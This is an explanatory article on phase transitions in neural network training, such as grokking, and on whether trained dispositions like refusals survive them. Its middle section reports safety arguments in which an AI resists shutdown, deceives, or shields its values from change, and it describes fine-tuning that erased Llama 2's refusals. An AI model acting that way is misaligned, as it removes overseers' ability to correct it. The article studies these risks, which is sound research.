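# Internal phase transitions in neural network training and the survival of learned dispositions

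## What is an internal phase transition, and what would it mean to survive one?

An internal phase transition is a qualitative change, within a short stretch of training, in how a neural network computes its answers. In one well-studied example, a small network that has memorized the answers to arithmetic problems starts computing them with a general rule. In another, a language model develops components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A network has usually learned a good deal before such a change, and how much of that learning survives is an open question. This matters in practice because developers often train a language model further after teaching it habits such as declining dangerous requests.

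The term "phase transition" comes from physics. When water is heated past its boiling point, its density drops suddenly. Physicists call the temperature a control parameter and the density, which registers the change, an order parameter. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the general idea of a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behavior as some control parameter varies. The term does not imply that networks obey the mathematics of boiling water. For a network in training, the control parameter is the amount of training so far. Arnold and colleagues measured how fast the text that language models produce changes from one point in training to the next. Different prompts gave different transition times, so a single training run can contain many transitions.

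### Training, circuits and tests

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss on a batch of examples, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Many training setups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights that don't help lower the loss shrink toward zero. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can examine the network as it was at step 1,000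 or step 10,000, or restart training from there with one thing changed.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, units that carry information from relevant tokens elsewhere in the text to the current token. The heads that work together on one behavior, along with any other units and weights involved, form a circuit, or mechanism. Researchers test whether a behavior depends on a circuit by ablation, which means switching the circuit off and seeing whether the behavior stops. They can also test the network off-distribution, on inputs that differ in kind from its training data, where two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on familiar inputs may produce different ones.

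### Behavior and mechanism can change at different times

A transition can occur in a network's behavior, meaning its outputs, or in its mechanism, meaning the computation that produces them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on AI internals and its use for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the two kinds of transition need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

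A network's internal mechanism can change before its test score does. A new circuit may form gradually while an older one still determines most of the output, and the score changes only once the new circuit has more influence than the old one. This happens in grokking, where a network begins to handle unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

The mechanism can also change without visibly affecting behavior. Two networks with identical outputs on a test set may compute them differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a brittle shortcut, and the same is true of one network at two checkpoints. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which different components take over an algorithm during training while the algorithm persists. A finding about the internals of one checkpoint may therefore not hold at the next.

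A network's behavior can change abruptly even if no single part of it does. In controlled experiments that the survey describes, many attention heads slowly took on the same function, and the network's overall performance jumped as their contributions added up. The jump would not have been visible in any individual head.

### How a measurement can create or conceal a jump

Part of the apparent suddenness comes from how researchers score the outputs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued this about abilities that seem to appear all at once as models get larger. Suppose an answer has L digits and the grader gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, a steady climb in p from 0.5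 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. For a ten-digit answer, the same climb gives 0.1%, 3% and 35%, which on a graph looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jump in performance became a smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the scoring works the same way for successive checkpoints of one model.

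Any threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a benchmark often reports only the probability that a continuous score exceeds some cutoff, and that this probability can change sharply while the score changes gradually. For example, suppose a model begins each reply with either a refusal or an acceptance, and always picks the more likely one. If further training moves the probability of refusing from 55% to 45%, every refusal turns into compliance, although very little has changed inside the model.

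However, the scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two multiple-choice exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability that models gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last two metrics vary continuously, but they still showed a tipping point once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice of metric accounts for only some reported transitions.

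Averaging causes the opposite error. A training curve usually shows the mean loss over all examples, so many sudden drops at different times average out to a gentle slope. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) introduce POLCA, a method for recovering the individual drops. POLCA splits the change in loss on each example according to the directions in which the weights moved, then groups examples whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. They tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but sums that require carrying a one made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97% of one group. About a third of the POLCA groups also showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already gone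 flat.

The largest model in that study had 40 million weights, so the study does not show how common such hidden changes are in large models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a similar example from grammar learning in a variant of the language model BERT. The model's overall loss on held-out text fell smoothly while its performance on phrases went through clear transitions. Researchers have to examine a model's mechanism to establish that it changed abruptly, because the loss can fall smoothly during a reorganization and a score can jump without one.

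### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a class of inputs, including inputs that the network did not see in training. The last condition matters most because it distinguishes a disposition from memorization. A model that refuses fifty particular requests because it has memorized them, but grants the fifty-first, does not have a disposition to refuse.

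The definition specifies behavior but not the mechanism that produces it, so the same disposition can in principle rest on different mechanisms at different times. Under this definition, survival also depends partly on how widely the behavior still applies. If a model still refuses certain requests in one language after a reorganization but now grants them in another, it has kept a narrower disposition.

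### Four possible outcomes

Suppose developers train a language model to decline requests to forge a doctor's note. At an early checkpoint it declines reliably, and researchers trace the behavior to a few attention heads, because the model writes the note when those heads are switched off. Training then continues on other material, and the network reorganizes. When the researchers test the model again at a later checkpoint, the disposition may have survived, through either the same mechanism or a new one. It may also be lost, or it may be dormant, meaning absent from ordinary tests but recoverable.

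| Outcome | Ordinary requests for a forged note | Same requests with the original heads off | Attempt at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the same mechanism | Declines | Writes the note | Not needed |
| Kept by a new mechanism | Declines | Still declines | Not needed |
| Lost | Writes the note | Writes the note | Relearns no faster than a model that never had the disposition |
| Dormant | Writes the note | Writes the note | Declines again after a changed prompt, a small edit to the weights, or unusually little retraining |

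Testing the model on ordinary requests separates the two cases of survival from the other two, provided that the researchers vary the wording enough to test a disposition and not a list of stored answers. They can then ablate the original heads to tell whether the old mechanism or a new one produces the behavior. Because switching off any large enough part of a network may disrupt its behavior, they should also switch off an equal number of unrelated heads as a separate control. If the model declines less often without the original heads but does not stop declining, the old mechanism and a new one probably both contribute, and a single checkpoint cannot show whether both will continue to do so.

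The original and new mechanisms can both refuse the usual requests yet respond differently to off-distribution ones. Perhaps the original heads reacted to the words "doctor's note", while the new mechanism responds to any attempt to deceive an employer. They would then differ when a user asks for "a letter from the clinic saying I was ill on Tuesday", or when a novelist wants a doctor's note for a scene. Developers who saw only the steady refusal rate would not know that the model had changed which requests it refuses.

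Telling a lost disposition from a dormant one is harder. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples meant to make it unconditionally obedient, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the score back to about 99%.

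The ten refusals might have revived a disposition that was there all along, or they might have taught it afresh. For facts, Zheng and colleagues ruled out the second explanation. They taught a model facts about invented people, then trained it on new people until its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. When they retrained it on questions about half of the old people, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The model could not have worked out one person's birthday from another's, so it must still have held the answers. Dispositions, however, naturally generalize to new cases. A model that learns to refuse five requests from scratch may well refuse a sixth, so testing it on unseen requests does not show whether the disposition survived.

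The better comparison is with a model that never had the disposition. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a control for invented facts, using the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model learned the correct fact, a second saw the same names, answers and sentence forms but never the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All versions then went through identical training on other facts, which made them partly forget. The first version relearned the correct fact faster than the second learned it, and the third had no such advantage. Earlier learning saved about 18% of the training updates that a wholly new fact would need.

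In Zhou's experiment, some of the old knowledge still showed in the model's answers. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found a similar saving in relearning even after the behavior had disappeared completely. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. In models that went from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, practically the same as the 25.4% a model scores on scrambled input. Yet models that had switched languages relearned their first language 14% faster than models with no previous exposure learned it, and the traces lay mainly in the network's earliest layers. A saving of 14% or 18% is evidence that something remains, but much weaker evidence that the whole disposition is intact and ready to return. Where to draw the line between dormant and lost is partly a matter of choice.

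Recovery without retraining on the old material would be more convincing, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) achieved it for facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained the language model OLMo 2 1B on new facts until it failed on many old ones. The new training had pushed the internal representations of the old facts in a common direction, toward the new answers, but left the differences between them mostly intact. Removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Besides this reversible shift, they found a slower drift, specific to each fact, that permanently eroded the memories. The same process could cause a disposition that is dormant at one checkpoint to be lost by a later one.

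All four of these studies followed networks through further training on new data, and none identified the kind of switch between mechanisms seen in grokking. They show how to test for dormancy, and that a disposition's failure to appear in ordinary tests is weak evidence that it has been lost. Whether a disposition typically goes dormant, disappears or persists when the network changes how it computes is a separate question.

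## Why might a reorganization erase a learned disposition, and why might it not?

AI safety researchers debated this question when they had few relevant experiments. They asked what would happen to alignment, meaning the dispositions that lead an AI system to act as its developers intend, if a system acquired those dispositions early in training and then became far more capable by changing how it computes. The best-known argument that the dispositions would fail concerns future systems and does not mention circuits. Later writers proposed a mechanism for the failure, and others gave reasons to expect the dispositions to carry over.

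### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalize far beyond its training, but its alignment will not. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and illustrates it with an imaginary company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then its abilities increase sharply, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown, using deception if that helps.

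The argument is that many different training tasks push a system toward the same general way of thinking, because accurate and useful thought has a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. That way of thinking works for almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes the system toward the goal its developers intend. A system can also achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running. A system that thinks well will therefore tend to override trained habits, such as accepting shutdown, that get in the way of whatever goal it has.

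Soares describes the goal as a free parameter, but a free parameter can keep its current value. If better thinking works equally well for any goal, it will leave good goals unchanged as well as bad ones. The threat comes from the usefulness of staying in operation, which endangers only dispositions that conflict with the system's goal. A system whose goal was to remain under its developers' control would have no reason to resist shutdown, although Soares considers giving a system a chosen goal an unsolved problem. The argument also has little bearing on a disposition such as declining to forge doctor's notes, which seldom affects whether a system keeps running.

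The main support for the argument is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored apes whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their aim, and they even invented condoms. People still feel hunger and desire, and as Soares notes, they feel no urge to rewire their brains so that they eat only to reproduce. The old dispositions survived a large gain in ability but stopped serving the purpose for which selection had favored them, which is a failure to generalize rather than an erasure.

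*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the analogy. Nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, but human culture lets people pass on what they learn. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, so even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training has no similar mass of discarded learning to recover. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) sums up the point by comparing AI training to a single continuous lifetime. Modern humans are also new brains that learned in a new environment, whereas a network that reorganizes during training continues from the weights it already had. Evolution therefore provides little evidence about what happens to dispositions inside one network.

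Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but still considers the danger real. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes attributes it to open-ended learning, where a system generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without human help. People today have much the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, yet they live with video games, ice cream and birth control. An AI that learned this way would likewise create options that nobody had in mind when training it, and the same motives might then lead to very different behavior. This could happen without any change to the AI's circuits, so even conclusive evidence that dispositions survive reorganizations would not resolve Byrnes's concern.

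A sharp left turn also need not be sudden. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) break the scenario into three claims: a system's capabilities generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition, and people can't intervene in time. They list a discrete phase transition only as an optional addition. They think one could happen if many skills improve steadily but a single missing skill holds them back. For example, once the system understands its own situation, it can suddenly make much better use of what it already knows. A phase transition could also be closer to a switch of mechanism, in which training finds a general learning method that replaces a collection of specialized heuristics. The most important question for the survival of dispositions is why alignment would fail during the transition,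 and they left that for a later post.

### A better algorithm growing alongside the old one

A later review of Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, offers a mechanism for that step and attributes the underlying idea to researchers at MIRI. It considers a network in reinforcement learning, where the network tries out actions and training strengthens the computations that led to reward. At first the network is a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. Training may then turn it into a coherent agent, which plans consistently toward one set of goals. Parts of the collection that plan slightly better may gradually gain influence until the whole network works as they do. Alternatively, the change may resemble grokking, with the agent taking over once it works well enough. In both cases the agent's goals may differ from those the heuristics jointly served. The reviewer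 presents these ideas as intuitions and admits not having worked on the problem.

The post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* explains how such a rival could develop substantially without anyone noticing. In a grokking network, the general algorithm starts forming almost as soon as training begins, and each step of gradient descent slightly improves it alongside memorization, as the next section describes. A loss landscape represents every possible setting of the weights as a location and the loss as the height of the ground, and a basin is a low-lying region. People often imagine that the network first settles in a basin for memorization, then drifts along the bottom until it happens to reach a path to a different basin for the general algorithm.

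Put together, the two posts give an argument with four premises:

1. Gradient descent can build a second mechanism for a task while the first still determines nearly all of the output.
2. If the second mechanism performs better, it eventually takes over.
3. The second mechanism stores its goals separately from the first.
4. Training favors the second mechanism for its performance, and not for having the same goals as the first.

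So the old mechanism's dispositions survive its replacement only by coincidence. *Visible loss landscape basins* adds that developers might not see the change coming, because a partly formed new mechanism could look like noise in interpretability tools.

At least for small networks that learn arithmetic, the best-supported premise is that two mechanisms grow at the same time. A commenter on the post suggested that the better mechanism, a general algorithm, may arrive late because it is useless until all its parts fit together, whereas a memorized table is useful from the first entry. According to the post, the finding may not generalize to large language models because, unlike the networks in grokking experiments, they don't have far more weights than their task requires.

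A new mechanism that performs better would plausibly take over from the old one, but arithmetic is an unusually simple case because each sum has one correct answer, which both mechanisms have to produce. Goals are less constrained, because many different goals can lead to the same behavior in training. Goals could therefore change, but this doesn't show that they are likely to. Neither post reports an experiment that tests the third premise, that a new mechanism would store its goals separately.

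The fourth premise depends on what the training still covers. Suppose a model has learned to decline requests for forged doctor's notes, and its training continues to include such requests and penalize compliance. A new mechanism that wrote the notes would have a higher loss on those examples, so training would disfavor it. If training no longer includes such requests, writing the notes does not raise the loss. The argument is therefore much stronger for a disposition that developers trained once and then left alone than for one they keep reinforcing. Even with continued reinforcement, the new mechanism only has to match the old one on the kinds of request that appear in training.

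### Do basins protect a mechanism?

If each mechanism had its own basin with high walls, a network would tend to keep the mechanism it had. *Visible loss landscape basins* expresses doubt that developers can rely on this, and commenters disputed the point in two ways.

One commenter argued that a basin, strictly speaking, contains only networks that run the same algorithm with the same intermediate representations. By this definition, a network moves to a different basin whenever training adds or removes a piece of circuitry, so a grokking network passes through dozens of basins before it settles in the largest. A network also cannot be in two basins at once, and a mixture of memorization and the general algorithm counts as a separate algorithm. The objection is mostly about vocabulary, since everyone in the exchange accepted that circuitry for the general algorithm builds up while the network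 still relies on memorization.

The other objection concerned whether low-loss paths connect different mechanisms. A commenter cited experiments on more realistic networks as evidence that two networks share a basin only if they generalize in similar ways. If so, a barrier would separate an old mechanism from a replacement that behaves differently. Others replied that the experiments had ruled out only straight paths, and that curved low-loss paths did connect networks with dissimilar mechanisms. One of them also examined a proof that such paths always exist, and concluded that the proof holds only for enormous networks, in which one layer has two units for every training example. If a curved path does exist, a network could change mechanisms without its loss ever rising, though gradient descent might not follow that path.

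*Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a basin as a region of weights within which a language model performs almost identically and outside which its abilities collapse. The researchers found these regions by making random changes to the weights, and the regions were larger in larger models. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, creates a basic basin, and later alignment training creates more specific ones for abilities such as safety, math and coding. The researchers argue that further training should preserve earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside the basin, but they also found that changes in the worst possible directions do harm very quickly. Because gradient descent does not change weights at random, robustness to random changes is only limited reassurance that earlier abilities will survive further training.

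### Path dependence and the survival of circuits

Much of the disagreement is about path dependence, the degree to which the final network depends on the order and details of its training. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) reviews evidence on both sides. Two findings suggest high path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes performed very differently on other tasks, and repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning setup can succeed or fail by chance.

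Grokking suggests low path dependence, because the network arrives at the exact algorithm regardless of what it was doing before. Hubinger also cited research that compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the data. The two methods tend to reach largely the same solutions, which suggests that the route matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both views plausible, along with positions in between.

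These findings can be reconciled because they concern different situations. Grokking shows that networks converge when a task has one exact solution. The copies of BERT diverged on tasks outside their training data, where training had not determined how they should respond. Dispositions matter most in the second situation. A network could therefore be certain to find the right algorithm for its training task while its behavior elsewhere still depended on chance events early in training.

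Suppose a network can learn feature A or feature B first. A makes it easier to learn C, which comes with a willingness to accept correction, while B makes it easier to learn D, which comes with deceptiveness. A network that has learned either C or D can't learn the other. If training stops there, the feature learned first determines the outcome. But if training continues and a later component, E, destroys both C and D as it forms, every network ends up with E, whichever feature it learned first. In the networks that had C, the willingness to accept correction would have looked stable until just before it disappeared.

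Whether anything like E exists depends on which circuits survive training. Some circuits may form early and last throughout training, while later ones replace others. The most worrying candidate for E is circuitry for general reasoning that forms late and displaces many specialized circuits because it handles more cases with the same number of weights. Even if it displaced the circuit behind a model's willingness to accept correction, the model might keep that disposition, because E might itself produce it.

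If early circuits survive, developers can test a network midway through training, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the result to hold for the finished one. They can also correct a bad disposition early and expect the correction to last. Small differences in training may then matter a great deal, though, so a developer who copied the method inexactly could get a network with different dispositions. If later circuits displace early ones, a good result midway may not hold, and early corrections may vanish. But the outcome would be much the same from run to run, so developers could predict it by examining finished networks from similar runs.

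### Reasons to expect dispositions to carry over

A learned disposition might survive a reorganization because the training signal that formed it can continue to support it. Alex Turner developed this idea in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), using shard theory, an account of how values form that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research center where Turner was a postdoc, defines shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile becomes more inclined to seek out friends and tell jokes. The Alignment Forum's page on *shard theory* says the same process occurs in neural networks. When a shard leads to reinforcement, the circuits that implement it grow stronger and become more likely to activate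 in similar situations.

Turner tells an openly speculative story about an AI that learns to value diamonds and still values them once it is highly intelligent. The AI starts with a concept of diamonds from pretraining, and its trainers reward it for approaching them. They also swap in other objects and penalize it for approaching those, so that it doesn't merely learn to like shiny things. Then they set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, that all end with a diamond and a reward. The AI forms more sophisticated concepts, but its decisions still rely on the concept of diamonds, so every reward reinforces that concept. Because the existing mechanism already earns the reward, gradient descent does little to build an alternative, which Turner calls "job security" for the concept.

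Grokking is a problem for a strong version of this claim, because a general algorithm takes over even though the network has already memorized its training examples and answers them correctly. One likely reason is weight decay, which favors a mechanism that does the same job with smaller weights even when there are no errors left to correct. So a mechanism that already works can still be replaced. The behavior is more likely to survive than the mechanism, since any replacement would also have to reach diamonds to earn the rewards. But the network could then be seeking diamonds for another reason, such as valuing the reward itself, and could behave differently once diamonds and rewards no longer coincided.

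Existing values may also influence what a system learns next. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine which experiences it will learn from. Later in Turner's story, the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how its values might change. It judges plans by how many diamonds they lead to, so it avoids plans that would make it care less about diamonds, since those would lead to fewer. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objected that diamonds would be only one of many things the AI had come to value, and saw no argument that it would settle on diamonds after reflecting on the conflicts between its values. In the discussion of that post, Turner pointed back to the AI's reasons for preventing changes to its values, but agreed that getting the right value to form is hard.

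This kind of protection requires a system that understands its training and can influence it. A network that learns arithmetic from a fixed set of examples can do neither. Even a capable agent might not notice gradient descent building a rival mechanism inside it. Turner also leaves open whether the value would survive a drastic change in how the AI sees the world, for example if it believed it was a robot and then discovered that it was running on a server farm. And an agent can protect harmful values as easily as good ones, as in Turner's story, where the AI kills everyone and goes on making diamonds.

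In a different reply, a comment on the essay, Robert Kirk doubted that a new mechanism would store its goals separately from the network's knowledge. Hubinger had described a network whose goals are rough approximations of what its developers want, while its general knowledge comes to include a much better description. Gradient descent could then discard the rough goals and connect the network's decisions to the better description, which would produce a large jump in performance. But if goals and knowledge rely on the same internal representations, a goal becomes more accurate as the network's understanding of the relevant concepts improves. The network would then have no separate description to switch to, or the shift would be smooth.

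By the same logic, a new mechanism that used the network's existing representation of deception could inherit some of the old mechanism's responses to deception. But using the same representation does not guarantee the same response. The network could recognize a request for a forged doctor's note as reliably as before and still write the note.

Pope is optimistic for another reason. Pope listed eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, and eleven advances in capability, such as better ways to balance model size against the amount of training data. Pope expected that none of the advances would cause problems for the techniques that ordinary engineering couldn't fix. The main exception was techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. If a technique still works on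 a redesigned model, developers can train the disposition again, but that does not show that a disposition in an individual network would survive a reorganization without retraining.

### Where the predictions differ

Pope proposed measuring the interference directly: pick an alignment technique and a capability technique, and check whether applying the second makes the first less effective. To bear on reorganizations, an experiment would have to train a disposition first, take the same network through a known change of mechanism, and then test it. The two sides would expect different results:

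| Experiment | If reorganizations erase dispositions | If dispositions carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training the disposition before the change, then test it on unseen inputs | No stronger than in a network that never had it | Clearly stronger than in such a network |
| Keep training it on one kind of request throughout, then test other kinds | Responses to the other kinds no longer resemble the earlier ones | Responses to the other kinds stay similar |
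| Give identical networks different early dispositions, then take all of them through the same change | The networks end up behaving alike | The differences persist |
| Compare how the old and new mechanisms represent the relevant requests | Mostly separate representations | Mostly shared representations |
| Let the old mechanism earn full reward, then search later checkpoints for a rival | A rival grows anyway | Any rival stays weak |

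The last two experiments test particular arguments, and their results could support different conclusions. A rival mechanism might grow even though the old one succeeds, and still reuse the old one's representations. The network would then replace the old mechanism but might keep the disposition.

The first three experiments also need a comparison network that trains for just as long on the same data but does not reorganize, perhaps because the researchers changed one training setting. Dispositions can fade during ordinary further training, as Llama 2's refusals did, so only a loss greater than the comparison network's would be evidence that the reorganization had an effect.

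## How does a network switch from memorizing to a general algorithm?

Grokking, or long-delayed generalization, is the change of mechanism that researchers have analyzed most completely. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect, in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables.

### The task and the delay

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With a modulus of 97, the count starts again at 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Power and colleagues wrote out complete tables for this and other operations, trained a network on a random part of each table, and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate, such as that 5 comes after 4, only from the equations in which they appeared.

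Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries used for training, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared and the two accuracy curves rose together.

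Networks trained on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 had not generalized by the end of training and still relied on memorized answers, even when the training data included 95% of the table.

### The algorithm inside a grokked network

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a network performs addition modulo 113 after grokking it. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then studied its weights and internal activity. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

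An ordinary clock face is enough to show the steps for 9 + 5. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 sits at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5. It then combines them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
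- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network finds this answer indirectly, by giving every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, equal to the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. The right answer gets the maximum score of 1, but three o'clock, 30 degrees away, gets 0.87. With a modulus of 113, the nearest wrong answer would get 0.998, almost the same score as the right one.

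The network solves this by using several circles at once. Suppose a second dial turns five times as fast, so that each hour is 150 degrees. The right answer gets the maximum on both dials, while its neighbors do well on one and badly on the other:

| Candidate answer | Slow dial | Fast dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
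| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Nanda and colleagues' main network used five such dials, which they call its key frequencies. The number n sat at 14n/113 of a full turn on the first dial, and at 35n/113, 41n/113, 42n/113 and 52n/113 on the others. Ablation confirmed the explanation, since removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

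### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They split the network's logits into waves of different frequencies and defined two measures. For restricted loss, they kept only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and computed the loss from those. A low value means the general algorithm can answer well by itself. For excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies, kept everything else, and computed the loss on the training examples. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. A high value therefore means the network now needs the general algorithm even for the examples it once memorized.

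The two measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this experiment was a single update of the weights.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
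| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Continues to fall |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts over 8,000 epochs from recalling memorized answers to its training examples to computing those answers by rotation. The ordinary training and test curves don't show this change. The generalizing circuit is in place well before test accuracy jumps. The jump comes during cleanup, when weight decay shrinks the memorizing circuit. The next section discusses how much of that circuit remains.

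Test accuracy lags behind because the network adds the logits of the two circuits. On a training pair, both circuits favor the right answer. On an unseen pair, the memorizing circuit has no stored answer, and its logits can outweigh the correct ones from the general circuit.

This timing matters for any experiment on whether dispositions survive. A researcher relying on test accuracy might train a disposition into the network at epoch 8,000, believing the mechanism had yet to change, when most of the change had already happened. The researcher could catch the mistake by computing restricted and excluded loss, but only after finding the final network's key frequencies, and only for tasks of this kind. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

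### Why the general algorithm wins

Weight decay creates pressure to replace a memorizing circuit even when that circuit already gets every training example right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this pressure to two opposing forces. The training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which requires larger logits and usually larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights back down. A circuit that produces large logits from small weights can keep both the loss and the weight penalty low. The paper calls a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

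Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network must store another answer for each new example. The general algorithm already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for a given level of confidence a memorizing circuit has a weight penalty of 0.4 units per training example, while the generalizing circuit has a penalty of 600 units regardless of the number of examples.

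| Training examples (invented) | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general algorithm | Weight decay favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 600 | Memorizing |
| 1,500 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 600 | The general algorithm |

The critical size here is 1,500 examples. A network that has memorized 3,000 examples can halve its penalty, with no loss of confidence, by switching to the general algorithm. With 500 examples, the same switch would triple the penalty. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double every penalty in the table without changing the critical size.

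Efficiency explains why the general algorithm wins, but explaining the delay also requires assuming that gradient descent learns the general algorithm more slowly than it memorizes. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted how much each table contributed to the output. Test loss fell after a delay when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. Its contribution never grew when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables were learned at the same speed.

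They then measured efficiency in real networks. To get pure memorizers, they trained networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. To get pure generalizers, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the rotation algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizers needed larger weights to produce logits of the same size, but the generalizers did not. Efficiency also varied a good deal with the random starting weights, so the critical dataset size differs somewhat from run to run.

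The theory led to two discoveries. One is ungrokking, in which a network loses its generalization when researchers train it further on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, in which a network generalizes only partially. Near the critical dataset size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with clearly partial generalization, one of them at 83% test accuracy, and many others hovered at middling accuracy for millions of epochs. The switch from memorizing to a general algorithm can therefore stop partway, with both circuits still contributing to the answers.

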